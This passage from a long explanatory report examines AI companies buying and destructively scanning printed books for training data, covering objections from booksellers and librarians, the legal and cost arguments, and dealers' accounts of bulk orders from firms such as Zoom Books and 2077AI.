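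The best-organised effort was a letter to the FTC, which enforces American competition and consumer law. More than a dozen groups signed it, according to Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026), which broke the story on 21 August. The Demand Progress Education Fund led the coalition, and Axios also named the Institute for Local Self-Reliance and the Consumer Federation of America. None of these three represents libraries, booksellers or authors, and the letter's main argument was about competition. The groups argued that text from before generative AI is valuable and nobody can make more of it, so a company that scans a book and pulps it keeps the text and leaves less for its rivals. They called this "hoard and destroy", but did not ask the FTC to restrict AI training.

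Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported that the groups wanted the FTC to decide whether the practice was an unfair method of competition, if necessary by using its power to order companies to hand over information. The argument is strongest for books with very few copies left. A rival can buy another copy of a common paperback, and Amazon's purchases suggest that plenty of books were still for sale. *AI Companies Are Destroying Books* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, endorsed a reply by Jack Nicastro in the libertarian magazine Reason, which argued that destructive scanning was an efficient way to digitise books and helped companies comply with copyright law. No investigation or public answer from the FTC had come to light by early December.

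Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, took up the cause at the end of August. Dunavin (2026), in *Murphy says AI companies are destroying rare books*, reported for the public radio station WSHU that Murphy accused companies like Anthropic of wanting to "destroy as much purely human-created work as they can". Anthropic's stated aim was instead to scan all the books in the world and keep the text, which many readers still found objectionable. No bill from Murphy on the subject had come to light by early December.

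## The objection of booksellers and librarians: what is lost with a copy

Campaigners told the FTC that destroying books harmed competition, but booksellers and librarians mostly objected that a printed book is a physical object with its own history, and that a scan keeps only part of it. Dawn Albinger, president of the Australian and New Zealand Association of Antiquarian Booksellers, argued that some things "cannot be examined and properly understood unless the physical object is to hand", as Chung (2026) reported in *AI labs buy, scan, shred millions of rare books*. ISBNdb, the data company whose sales page had set off the summer's controversy, took the opposite view, calling a book "a delivery mechanism for information" and writing of a scanned copy: "The book is not destroyed. Its value has migrated."

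### Object, text and access

Critics of the scanning tend to make three claims at once, each needing different evidence: the world has lost an object, it has lost a text, and the public has lost access to that text. One software-generated entry in the OECD monitor, for example, attributes "loss of cultural heritage and public access to knowledge" to the practice.

A contractor who cuts up a book and recycles the paper destroys an object, so the first claim is true of every book that Anthropic had scanned this way. How much the loss matters depends on whether that copy contained anything that other copies lack.

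A text disappears only if no other copy survives and Anthropic's scan is lost too. Anthropic intended to keep its files permanently, so the text should still exist even if the company destroyed the last copy. But a library has a duty to look after its collection, while a company can delete its files or go bankrupt.

Whether the public loses access to a book when Anthropic cuts up a copy depends on how many other copies exist. Destroying one copy of a novel held by hundreds of libraries doesn't stop anyone from reading it, but destroying the last copy that anyone could buy, borrow or consult does, even though the text survives on the company's servers. There is little public evidence about which titles Anthropic bought.

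In *Les livres rares, nouvelle matière première pour l'intelligence artificielle*, published in the French edition of The Art Newspaper, Desneuf (2026) was concerned mainly with access, and objected that Anthropic alone decides what happens to a scanned book's contents. The Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg and Gallica, the French national library's online collection, scan books so that the public can read them. The comparison is fair for books out of copyright, but Anthropic could not have shared scans of newer books without legal risk. A US appeals court ruled against the Internet Archive in 2024 for lending scans of such books, and Alsup approved Anthropic's scans partly because the company had not shared them.

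### What a copy carries besides its text

Copy-specific evidence is whatever one physical copy of a book carries besides its text. SmarterArticles listed bookplates, signatures, library stamps and booksellers' pencil codes, which can show a historian who owned a book and where it travelled. Marginal notes record what a reader thought of the text. Albinger mentioned notes by eyewitnesses that correct historical accounts.

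Bindings can contain texts of their own. Early bookbinders strengthened spines and covers with scraps of old manuscripts, and Albinger pointed out that such scraps have turned up in books published much later. A cutting machine removes the part of the book where these scraps are likely to be.

Paper is evidence too, since a watermark can help to date a book or expose a forgery. Some uses become apparent only centuries later. In ArtsHub's *AI companies are destroying old and rare books*, the philosopher Patrick Stokes gave the example of vellum, the animal skin on which medieval scribes wrote. Historians can now test its DNA to learn about livestock and trade routes. Even a careful scan can miss evidence like this, because nobody can record it before they know it exists.

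Copies of one edition can also differ in their wording. Printers using hand presses often corrected mistakes partway through a run and sold the uncorrected sheets along with the corrected ones. *Guidelines for Planning the Digitization of Rare Book and Manuscript Collections* (2014), from the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA), warned of "significant variation within the same edition". Modern publishers also correct errors between printings, often without changing the ISBN, so a company buying from a list of ISBNs would not know which version it was getting.

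Anthropic's scans may have kept more of this evidence than critics assume. *AI training using second-hand books*, a blog post by the psychology practice Praxis Psychologie Berlin, lists dedications and marginal notes among the things a scan may not capture. But Anthropic's contractors made an image of every page, so a pencilled note should be visible in the PDF unless they trimmed it off. The binding, the paper and anything hidden in the spine are gone, and outside historians cannot look at the images.

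### What old copies revealed about Copernicus

Nicolaus Copernicus argued in *De revolutionibus* (1543) that the Earth orbits the Sun. In a best-selling 1959 history of astronomy, the novelist Arthur Koestler called Copernicus's work "the book that nobody read", according to Harvard Magazine's *The Copernicus Quest* (2003). Nobody could test that claim by studying the text, because the text is the same whether or not people read it.

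In 1970 the Harvard historian Owen Gingerich came across a first edition of Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* at the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh, full of notes by Erasmus Reinhold. Physics World described Reinhold as the leading astronomy teacher of northern Europe in the 1540s. He had corrected some of Copernicus's calculations and rederived some of his results, according to *The Book Nobody Read*, the London Review of Books' review of Gingerich's later book about his search. Koestler would have expected an expert like Reinhold to know the work, so this copy alone did not disprove Koestler's claim. Gingerich therefore set out to find every surviving copy of the first two editions, from 1543 and 1566.

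The search took thirty years. Harvard Gazette's *Harvard science historian publishes results of unprecedented 30-year census of Copernican masterpiece* (2002) explained that the historian described each copy's past owners, notes and condition. He found 601 copies, about half of those printed, and they contained a surprising amount of writing. Thomas Digges, the first Copernican in England, had written "The common opinion errs" on his title page. Michael Maestlin, who taught Johannes Kepler, had worked out who wrote the anonymous advice to readers at the front of the book.

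The census also gave historians a better idea of how far the Roman Inquisition had managed to censor science, according to SpaceNews. The Inquisition had ordered changes to particular passages, so crossings-out in a copy show whether its owner obeyed.

Anyone who wanted only Copernicus's text could have kept one copy of each edition and pulped the nearly 600 others. The example has limits as an argument against Anthropic, because nothing in the public record shows the company cutting up a sixteenth-century book, and historians will probably learn less from the underlining in a 1990s management textbook. But Copernicus's readers didn't know that their notes would matter, and the same may be true of people who mark up books today.

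### What library bodies recommend

IFLA tells librarians to keep preserving the originals after scanning them, to document which copy they used, and to offer the results free worldwide. It also warns that some automated mass-scanning equipment may damage rare and fragile books. Anthropic destroyed the originals and did not make its scans public. But IFLA was advising libraries on rare books and manuscripts, so while its guidance shows how a careful institution treats a rare book, it is of little help in deciding how to treat a second-hand paperback.

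*The Evidence in Hand* (Nichols and Smith, 2001) came closer to the problem of the paperback. It is the report of a task force set up by the Council on Library and Information Resources in the United States. The task force left out books printed before 1801, because libraries always keep those, and concentrated on items with little market value that survive in many copies. It compared copying a book to translating it, because something is always lost and a good copy loses as little as possible. It argued that a library should keep the original if a copy cannot preserve the qualities that show the text to be authentic.

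The task force also accepted that libraries cannot save everything. A committee of the Modern Language Association had asserted that even mass-produced books have unique physical qualities, and the writer Nicholson Baker had accused libraries of failing to look after their books and serials. The task force complained that neither had explained how to set priorities, and that Baker had not addressed who would pay. It suggested investigating repositories that would keep a "last, best copy" of American publications, with a register showing where the originals of digitised items were.

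Under this approach, a company could reasonably cut up an ordinary paperback if someone had first checked that a good copy would remain elsewhere. Anthropic has denied destroying rare or antiquarian books, but no such check appears in the public record.

Even a careful check could miss books that become valuable later. Nichols and Smith noted that 80% of American silent films have vanished, many of them before institutions understood their worth, and that scholars had only recently begun to value cheap nineteenth-century print. Roger Sonnewald, an antiquarian bookseller in Tübingen, told the German broadcaster SWR that some old books need time on the shelf before anyone wants them.

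Libraries have also destroyed books after copying them. In *Against the Universal Library*, Lossin wrote that her colleagues called this "digital migration", which she thought was a dishonest euphemism. Her complaint shows that people in libraries objected to replacing paper with files well before AI companies did it.

Library organisations have been much quieter about Anthropic than individual librarians. Neither IFLA nor any national library association appears to have condemned Project Panama by early December. The Library Copyright Alliance, which represents major American library associations, holds that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, according to *Research Library Collections and AI*. Libraries rely on fair use for some of their own copying, so they have a reason to defend it. But the alliance's position concerns training and does not mean it approves of the pulping.

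### Goldin's argument about private texts and missing records

Hana Lee Goldin, a librarian who writes a newsletter on information literacy, makes the most ambitious version of the objection. *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This* (Goldin, 2026) argues that book destruction changes whenever the technology of copying changes. Goldin counts two earlier shifts and calls the present one the third era of "libricide", or the killing of books. People could see what was happening when armies, churches and censors destroyed books, or when a library let its roof leak, but anonymous middlemen ordering used books look like ordinary customers.

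Goldin objects that the text passes into a private collection. If Anthropic holds the only surviving copy of a book, readers cannot check a model's output about it. She also objects that no public record lists the titles the company took, so nobody can prove a loss or hold anyone responsible.

Her point about the record is the stronger one because it holds even if none of the books were rare. Anthropic built a catalogue of its scans, so it presumably has a list, but no one outside can compare it with what libraries own. A public list gives people a chance to object. In The Yale Review's *The End of Books*, an academic at an American state university recalled a library cull that began with a spreadsheet of several thousand titles. Staff had a few weeks to defend the books they wanted to keep, students borrowed some to raise the books' borrowing figures, and academics took others into their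 offices. They saved a few, and the rest went into a dumpster.

Goldin overstates her case in places. She writes that nothing survives to show that a book was ever there, but library catalogues and ISBN databases still record its publication. They just don't show that a particular copy was scanned, and no other public record does either. She also says the silence has no precedent, although libraries and dealers have long thrown books away without announcing it. Her worry about checking a model's output applies only where Anthropic destroyed the last copy that the public could consult, and nobody has publicly identified such a book.

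### Where booksellers draw the line

Booksellers who value books as objects do not necessarily want to save every copy. The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI*, which drew on Guardian reporting, quoted several Australian dealers who distinguished common books from unique ones. Tim White of Books for Cooks would not mourn a $20 book with half a million copies in Australia, but called the destruction of a one-off "horrific". Nick Dawes, who has about 500,000 books, would happily sell in bulk, but would not sell the only known copy of a book to a buyer who meant to cut it up. Dealers themselves have long cut up rare volumes to sell the illustrations.

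Dealers elsewhere were also worried, but knew of few cases. Susan Benne, executive director of the Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America, called the possible loss of special items "really, really upsetting" for people who value print. She said neither she nor the association's other members had heard of anyone buying rare books solely to train AI, according to Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books*.

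In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, the American dealer Scott Brown described selling four books for $439 to buyers he took to be AI companies. Three were specialist works that he would not ordinarily have stocked. He hesitated over the fourth, a first edition of the children's book *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, because his $150 copy was the cheapest on the online marketplace AbeBooks.

Brown informally surveyed other booksellers and found that most disliked the sales but were looking for a compromise in which they would keep back books whose value as artefacts outweighed an AI company's need for the text. That rule is hard to apply when a scarce copy is also the only way to get the text. One bookseller worried about selling an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism, and Brown did not know whether she should save it for some future radical or let a company destroy it so that at least one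 model would be trained on a book about the subject.

Non-destructive scanning would have spared sellers the choice. Brown thought that following Google's example would have cost Anthropic only "a few extra million". That is probably too low, since an extra five cents a page for two million 300-page books comes to $30 million. SmarterArticles accepted that the difference was real money, but called it a rounding error beside a training budget of billions.

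### The comparison with book burning

Brown called Project Panama one of the largest "libricides" on record, a word that usually implies persecution. In *Libricide is more destructive in modern times*, a newspaper review of Rebecca Knuth's book *Libricide*, Chung Ah-young (2010) explained that oppressors target books and libraries because these represent their owners' identities.

*Bedrohte Bücher*, the German edition of Richard Ovenden's *Burning the Books*, begins its history of attacks on knowledge with the best-known example, the Nazi book burnings of May 1933. Nearly 40,000 people in Berlin watched students burn thousands of volumes from Magnus Hirschfeld's Institute for Sexual Science, together with works by Jewish and other "un-German" writers. Ovenden, who runs the Bodleian Libraries at Oxford, said in the university's *Bodley's Librarian* that more recent attackers "want to eradicate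 the ability of people to form their own ideas".

Piper accepted Ovenden's account of the past but replied that Anthropic bought the books because it valued their content. This is a good reason to reject the comparison with 1933. It does not answer Albinger's objection, because a manuscript hidden in a binding is lost whether or not the person operating the cutter meant harm.

Stokes also thought motive mattered, but he held it against Anthropic, arguing that the company destroyed the books to protect itself legally and that this was not a good enough reason. The evidence points more towards cost. Brown quoted an internal document saying that the cutting would "provide cost effective conversion", and the programme predated Alsup's ruling. Cost does not fully explain why Anthropic also threw away the loose pages, although storing millions of unbound books would have been expensive. Stokes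 could still argue that saving money is a poor reason to destroy a book, but that is harder to argue when thousands of other copies survive.

*Fahrenheit 451 or Rainbows End*, a post on the copyright law blog TechnoLlama, drew a closer parallel with Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End*. In the novel, a project shreds library books to preserve their contents digitally for the good of humanity, and protesters pour glue into the shredders. Anthropic, by contrast, kept its digital copies for itself.

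Ovenden counts underfunding as well as burning among the threats to knowledge, and he worries that technology companies have in effect privatised its storage. One of his examples probably involved no malice. The British Home Office destroyed the landing cards of the "Windrush generation", migrants who had come to Britain after the Second World War, and later demanded proof that they had lived there continuously. It admitted wrongly deporting at least 83 people. Ovenden also writes that libraries discard duplicates every day, and that not everything can or should survive.

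He published the original book in 2020, before Project Panama began. His reasoning gives little support to the claim that pulping a common paperback is an attack on knowledge. But it would count against destroying a unique book, even by accident, and against leaving a company as the only holder of its text.

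## The defence: common books, lawfully bought, whose text survives

Anthropic's defenders argue that it disposed of its books much as libraries and used-book dealers dispose of theirs, except that it kept the text. Dealers sold the books willingly, and the owner of a book may destroy it. If the same paperbacks had gone straight to a recycling plant, the paper would still have been lost, and no scan would have been made.

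Buying books was also an improvement on pirating them. When Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025, the Authors Guild predicted that it would push AI companies towards acquiring books "legally, through licensing", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*. By then Anthropic had already found a legal way to acquire books without a licence, by buying them. It can keep its scans of the books it bought, but must certify in writing that it has destroyed the pirated files (Ropes & Gray, 2025).

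### What Anthropic has said

Most of Anthropic's public comments have come from its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, and concern the lawsuit. In September 2025 she said the settlement "simply resolves narrow claims about how certain materials were obtained". She was mostly right. The authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser also defined the class by the pirated downloads in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). But her phrase leaves out the claims over past scanning and training that class members gave up.

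Sridhar went further when the settlement won final approval in July 2026, saying the ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic settles with authors and publishers for $1.5B in landmark copyright case* (2026). The ruling stands, but a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning. Willison (2025) thought the case supported buying used books and scanning them destructively, but was unsure whether judges in other lawsuits would agree.

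She also said that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had claimed their share. *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, gives 91% as the share of books claimed, which is a different measure because one publisher can own thousands of titles. Neither figure shows what authors think of the destructive scanning of printed books, since someone who objects to it can still accept $3,000 for a pirated copy.

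An Anthropic spokesperson finally addressed the destruction when the anger turned to rare books that summer. *Millions of books are reportedly being slaughtered to train AI* (Tom's Guide) quotes the statement: "None of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books." The company added that it bought books from "regular commercial markets" and that AI developers widely use books for training. *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies* (Sataua, 2026) included the same denial on 31 July.

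The denial is firm, and a company that is often sued has good reason to avoid a plain falsehood. But the denial depends on the word "rare", which Anthropic did not define. A dealer might use it for a valuable first edition, while a librarian might use it for any book that few institutions hold. An out-of-print engineering manual with four surviving copies would be rare to the librarian even if it sold for $8. The reference to regular commercial markets doesn't clarify much either, since scarce books are sold on the same websites as common ones.

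The spokesperson also described Anthropic's programmes in the present tense, which does not strictly cover what they did in 2024. "We buy books" suggests that Anthropic was still buying in the summer of 2026, which outsiders had only been able to guess, but it doesn't show whether contractors were still cutting the books up. Anthropic could answer most of these questions by publishing its definition of "rare" and a list of the titles it scanned, neither of which is public.

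In its background points to Tom's Guide, Anthropic misleadingly said that *Bartz* "specifically concerns" downloads from the two pirate libraries. That is true of the settlement, but the authors had also sued over the training and the scanning of the destroyed books, and Alsup ruled on both.

### Bruggeman's case against the outrage

Jacob Bruggeman, who spent years reselling used books, makes the fullest argument of any outside commentator. Bruggeman (2026) wrote *Anthropic is “destructively scanning” millions of books. Should you care?* in response to posts on X that accused the company of "brutally murdering" books. One post, with 18 million views, mourned the "sum of human thought, digitized and shredded".

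Bruggeman's main point is that people throw books away all the time. Librarians regularly remove old, damaged or little-borrowed books to make room for others, a practice they call weeding. He quoted Matthew Battles, then a librarian at Harvard, who wrote two decades ago that major libraries were "hemorrhaging books by the heap". Bruggeman also cited Nicholson Baker's *Double Fold*, which described how libraries cut up bound newspapers for microfilming. Baker reported that administrators in San Francisco sent a few hundred thousand books to a landfill after discovering that the new public library was too small for them.

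Bruggeman had seen the surplus himself. From the age of 16 until partway through graduate school, he bought tens of thousands of books at estate and library sales and resold them on Amazon. On the last day of a sale, $5 could buy a box of 40, and the leftovers went to a landfill or a recycler. He took home 500 to 600 books at a time, looked up each ISBN and listed only those that would sell for more than $7.50. Usually 60 to 70% of the books he took home were not worth listing.

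He therefore saw little harm in giving an AI company a copy of *Slow Wine 2012*, a guide to Italian vineyards, that would otherwise sit in a bookseller's basement in Idaho. He also cited Melanie Walsh, an information scientist at the University of Washington, who had told the New Yorker that obscure academic books "may make a bigger impact as part of a Claude model". This is a good reply to people who think an unread book is safe merely because it is on a shelf. But a scan that stays in a private archive influences nobody, so the reply applies only to books that Anthropic used for training.

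Bruggeman was right that the scanning was fair use, but he supported this with a passage about training, in which Judge Alsup said it would be "unthinkable" to charge people each time they recalled a book. Alsup approved the scans on the narrower ground that they changed the books' format.

Bruggeman was also answering the most exaggerated version of the complaint. His essay is much more persuasive against the viral posts than against a bookseller who objects only to cutting up scarce books.

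### Would the books have been pulped anyway?

Bruggeman's evidence shows that disposal is common, but he gave no annual total for dealers, publishers or libraries that could be compared with Anthropic's purchases. The San Francisco library sent a few hundred thousand books to landfill. The proposal from Anthropic's scanning contractor covered 500,000 to two million in six months, so the company may have wanted to cut up several times as many in half a year. Battles wrote of "millions of volumes", but he was counting books that libraries sold or moved into storage, which survived, as well as those they pulped.

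Bruggeman's 60 to 70% cannot be applied to Anthropic's purchases. His rejects were books that no reseller would bother to list, whereas Anthropic bought at least partly from the inventories of large dealers, who had already sorted their stock and kept what they thought might sell. Some of those books would have gone to readers and the dealers would eventually have cleared out the rest, but there are no public data on the proportions.

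The claim is probably true of many surplus copies of old bestsellers. It is weakest for specialist books, which may sit unsold for years before someone who badly needs one buys it. In a forum discussion of Edwards's article, one commenter defended the scanning, saying that libraries and charity shops receive thousands of donated books that hardly anyone wants. Like many booksellers, the commenter made an exception for rare books.

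Weeding also involves some judgement. Bruggeman himself described it as a set of "active choices about which titles to keep, and why". A librarian may choose badly or in a hurry, but still looks at the title and can put the book back. Anthropic is not known to have made such a check.

### Could Anthropic have scanned the books without cutting them?

Gonzales pointed out that Google had scanned more than 40 million books without destroying them. Google announced the project in 2004, so even averaged over all the years to 2026, that is about 1.8 million books a year. The contractor's proposal to Anthropic works out at one to four million a year. Non-destructive scanning can evidently reach that range, at least for a company with Google's money and patience. Google had little choice but to keep the books intact, because it had to return them to the libraries.

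At the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, an operator rests the open book in a V-shaped cradle, lowers a sheet of glass to flatten the pages, photographs them and turns to the next pair by hand.

Photographing bound books could be much slower than feeding loose sheets through a machine. As a rough calculation, if an operator photographs ten pages a minute, a 300-page book takes half an hour and a million of them take 500,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 250 people. If a sheet-fed scanner handles 100 pages a minute, the same job takes about 50,000 hours, or 25 people for a year, plus the time spent cutting. The difference mattered because Anthropic wanted its books scanned within months.

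Cutting can also produce better images, because a loose page lies flat while a bound one curves towards the spine. AI Central's *Why Anthropic Burned the Books* gave the resolution as 1,200 dots per inch for a destructive scan and 300 for a non-destructive one. The comparison comes from an interested party, the publisher Castalia Library, which cuts up books to reprint them. The extra detail is useful for a fine reprint, but Anthropic mainly needed legible text, and 300 dots per inch is usually enough for software to read ordinary print.

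Castalia is an awkward ally for Anthropic because it reported destroying the kinds of books that Anthropic says it does not destroy. These included a rare first edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, cut up to produce 1,100 leather-bound copies, and one of only 300 copies of a 1900 bibliography of military books. Castalia also rebinds the books it cuts, which shows that a company can use a fast scanner without throwing the pages away. Rebinding a million used paperbacks would cost more than most of them are worth, but a company could afford to rebind a few scarce books.

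Developers can also share scans that already exist. In June 2025 Harvard released nearly a million library books to AI researchers (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI and Microsoft are teaming up with Harvard’s libraries to train AI*). The books are in 254 languages, and some date from the fifteenth century. Google helped by allowing the release of public-domain volumes from Google Books, according to MarketBeat. Any number of companies can train on the same scans without each having to cut up its own copies. But Harvard could share these books because they were out of copyright, so they could not replace the recent, professionally edited prose that Anthropic wanted.

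### What careful scanning would have cost

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate exactly how much cutting the books saved without knowing the prices it paid, but outsiders can estimate how large a saving per page would matter. For a million 300-page books, each extra cent per page adds $3 million to the cost.

| Extra cost per page | Extra cost for one million books | Compared with the $1.5 billion settlement |
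|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $3 million | 0.2% |
| 5 cents | $15 million | 1% |
| 10 cents | $30 million | 2% |
| 50 cents | $150 million | 10% |
| $5 | $1.5 billion | 100% |

The earlier calculation helps show which row is realistic. In it, turning pages by hand took 450,000 more hours than feeding loose sheets. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that comes to $9 million, or three cents a page. Equipment, buildings and supervision would add to this, so five to ten cents is a plausible guess. The extra cost of careful scanning would have matched the settlement only at $5 a page, or $1,500 a book.

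The settlement resolved piracy claims, so it is relevant here only as a measure of what Anthropic could afford. Fortune (2025) reported that it was more than a tenth of the funding the company had just raised. An extra $30 million for gentler scanning would have been a little over 0.2% of that funding, so Anthropic could easily have afforded it by then.

The saving would have looked larger in 2024, when the programme began. At five to ten cents a page, careful scanning would have added $15 million to $30 million for each million books. Total spending was in the tens of millions, so this could have doubled the project's cost. A manager comparing quotations would have had good reason to choose cutting the books, even if the saving was small compared with the company's later fundraising.

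Musk told SpaceXAI to spare rare books, which implies that an AI company can afford to preserve some of what it buys, although he gave no figures. His instruction left the company free to cut up common books, so his position on ordinary paperbacks is much the same as Anthropic's.

Sparing only the rare books would be cheap. If one book in a hundred needed careful scanning, at an extra ten cents a page, scanning a million books would cost an additional $300,000. The company would also have to identify the rare ones. Software could check most modern titles against library catalogues by ISBN, but publishers only began using ISBNs around 1970, so somebody would have to identify many older books by hand.

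### Why not keep the paper as well?

Storing a million books costs money every year, and keeping them would also have weakened Anthropic's format-change defence. When the company started cutting up books, it could not have known how much weight Alsup would give to the destruction of the originals, but any company that has since read his ruling knows that pulping them is safer than keeping them.

Alsup's reasoning is hardest to apply to the outcome many book lovers would prefer, in which a company scans a book carefully and then donates it to a library. The company would keep a digital copy of a book it no longer owned, while readers borrowed the original. A court might still find that fair, but the company could not argue that the digital copy had simply replaced the printed one.

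This legal problem does not arise with books that are out of copyright, which in the United States now include everything published before 1931. Anyone may scan such a book and then keep it, sell it or give it away. Antiquarian dealers worry most about these books, and copyright gives a company no reason to destroy them, though it can still cite the cost of turning pages and renting shelves.

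## Whether rare books or last copies were destroyed

Nobody has publicly identified a rare book, or the last copy of any book, that Anthropic destroyed. But the company has not published a list of the titles it scanned, so nobody can rule out that it destroyed such books. Most of the evidence that alarmed booksellers in 2026 concerns other buyers, and Amazon is the only large AI developer it points to.

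### What the court record shows about Anthropic

Edwards, who covered the ruling for Ars Technica in June 2025, found no indication in the court documents that Anthropic had destroyed rare books. Slashdot described Anthropic ordering large batches from second-hand dealers, which is consistent with this finding, since such orders would consist mostly of common paperbacks and old library stock.

The court record is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the authors were suing over copyright and neither side had any reason to find out how many copies of a book survived. Buying in bulk also makes it more likely that a rare book will be destroyed by accident. Someone who orders 30,000 books at once won't look at each of them, and old library stock includes specialist works that few libraries bought. The buyers' reference to "less common" books remains unexplained.

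AI companies also buy new books. In January 2026 the wholesaler Ingram, which Friedman had named as one of Anthropic's suppliers, wrote to publishers about a "growing trend in the wholesale book market" of AI companies buying printed copies to scan. Ingram offered not to sell the publishers' books to these companies, according to Publishers Weekly (2026). Purchases of new books are the least worrying, since a publisher that still supplies a wholesaler can usually print more copies.

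### The orders from Zoom Books

At 2.53 a.m. on 30 April 2026, Michael Ströter of Bielefeld, Germany, received the first of several orders from Zoom Books, a Canadian company that calls itself North America's leading book recycling firm. Praxis Psychologie Berlin reports that Ströter is retired and sells second-hand books as a hobby, usually no more than three a day. Dealers at first suspected fraud, according to Feedbagel's *Alte Bücher als KI-Trainingsmaterial*, a summary of a German news report.

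Other German dealers were getting the same orders. Tischer (2026), in *Kaufen KI-Unternehmen deutsche Antiquariate leer?* ("Are AI companies buying German second-hand bookshops empty?"), reported that the company had bought up to 1,000 books from a single dealer, apparently at random. Similar accounts came from Spain in May and from Switzerland in June (Hubacher 2026, *Rätsel um plötzliche Bücher-Bestellungen bei Antiquariaten*).

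American sellers had noticed Zoom Books earlier in the year. In *Is Amazon Facilitating AI Destruction of Books?*, Steiner (2026) quoted one who had just received an order for about 62 books, most of them in foreign languages. Sellers could not easily refuse orders, because Amazon threatens to deactivate accounts with cancellation rates above 2.5%. One seller's rate went from zero to 8.55% after they cancelled a single order. A small dealer who holds back a scarce book may therefore risk losing their account.

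Most of the titles dealers described were ordinary. Matthias Wagner, who has a shop in Berlin's Köpenick district, sold Zoom Books a 1980 biography of Bismarck, a screenwriting guide and an illustrated book on birds of prey, according to HEIST's *Is an Unknown AI Buying Up Rare Berlin Books, Then Destroying Them?* (2026). A German online dealer told the Swiss public broadcaster SRF that the company wanted non-fiction with ISBNs from 1970 onwards, the opposite of rarities. These were "Lagerleichen" (roughly, stockroom corpses) that nobody had wanted for years. SRF's *Jagd auf alte Bücher* ("The hunt for old books") also reported the dealer's estimate that the buying covered 700,000 titles in Germany and three million worldwide, but gave no basis for either figure.

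One American seller told Steiner that Zoom Books and another company, CollegeBooksDirect, now made up more than half of their sales. Some of the titles were more obscure, including a collection of General Israel Putnam's orders from 1777. That text first appeared as a book in the 1890s and has modern reprints. The seller did not say which edition was sold, so it could have been an original, which might be scarce, or a reprint that is easy to replace.

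It is unclear why a reseller would pay to ship such books across the Atlantic. The dealer who spoke to SRF thought resale was out of the question, partly because Zoom Books bought exactly one copy of each title, as a company would if it needed only the text. But a dealer sees only their own sales, and Zoom Books may have bought more copies elsewhere. The night-time orders are weak evidence, since three in the morning in Germany is still the previous evening in Canada.

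Steiner also reported an explanation that does not involve AI. A bookseller on Reddit suggested that Zoom Books was trying to corner the market in niche titles. If a company owns the only three copies on sale, anyone who wants one has to buy from it. The bookseller admitted that this "doesn't make the most sense", but it would account for purchases of obscure books that rarely sell.

### What Zoom Books has denied

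Zoom Books rejected the Spanish report, published in the newspaper Demócrata, as "categorically false". It told the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch that it does not "digitize or destroy" books to train AI "nor for any other purpose" (Somers, 2026, *Zoom Books Responds To Accusations of Selling Books For AI Scraping*). The Next Web reported that the company later said it resells books intact and recycles only those it cannot find a home for. The two statements are not quite consistent, since recycling a book normally destroys it.

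Zoom Books, citing confidentiality agreements, would not say whether it sells intact books to AI companies that then scan them. Its denial may therefore be true, but it doesn't settle what happens to the books after it sells them. No dealer has proof that anyone destroyed a book that went to Zoom Books.

The most serious allegation against the company comes from a Catalan newsletter. In *L'espoli silenciós II* ("The silent plunder II"), xaviviro writes that Zoom Books posted articles on its website describing a "newly validated" business model in which AI companies buy used books wholesale, scan them, destroy them and train on the text. The articles also pointed out that buying physical books produces invoices that a company can show to regulators. The pages later disappeared from both the site and the Internet Archive's record of it.

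xaviviro called this irrefutable proof, which is too strong. If the quotations are accurate, they show that Zoom Books knew about the demand and probably hoped to profit from it, but a company can write about a market without having sold anything in it. An update to the newsletter in June was more careful. It described the pattern of purchases as documented and the final buyer as an inference.

### The list that 2077AI sent to Dutch dealers

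The Dutch case is better documented because the buyer put its request in writing. Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian bookseller in Haarlem, received an email from a woman who said she worked for 2077AI, a Singapore-based company. She wrote that the company was collecting books "in multiple languages, currently mainly in English", and attached a long list of ISBNs, according to NL Times' *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (2026). De Vries and several other Dutch dealers who received the message took it for spam.

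De Vries later gave Fortune the spreadsheet, which listed 3,001 titles. Most were from 2020 and 2021, and many came from large academic publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley, Routledge and Oxford University Press. In the email, the sender asked for a quotation that included shipping to China but did not mention AI or say what the books were for. Sataua (2026) reported in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* that 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions.

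Books from 2020 and 2021 would suit an AI developer because they are recent but predate ChatGPT. Those dates do not fit the fear that the company was after rare books. A 2021 Routledge textbook is an odd thing to request from an antiquarian dealer, and de Vries told Sataua that he doesn't do bulk trade. There is no public evidence that any Dutch dealer filled the order, so it shows what one company was looking for but doesn't show that anyone destroyed a book.

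### What ISBNdb was offering

ISBNdb's withdrawn sales pages are similar evidence. According to 404 Media, the company told AI developers that "the world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf" and praised books as "dense, edited, authoritative". 404 Media also reported that ISBNdb has since denied ever dealing in books, for AI training or any other purpose. The company told Sataua that it had never launched the service.

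No known customer, shipment or invoice contradicts that. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data*, nevertheless refers to "centuries-old" volumes that had survived wars. ISBNdb would be an unlikely source for such books, since its database is organised around ISBNs, which date only from the late 1960s.

### 404 Media's tracking device

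Only one investigation, by 404 Media, has followed a book from a dealer to a scanning site. A bookseller, who took part on condition of anonymity, hid the outlet's AirTag in an order of around 1,000 books placed through Biblio, a marketplace that does not tell sellers who the buyer is. Sellers send their books to Biblio's warehouse, where staff sort them and send them on. Booksellers suspected that AI companies were behind orders like this one because the choice of books seemed random and the buyers, unlike libraries, did not care about price.

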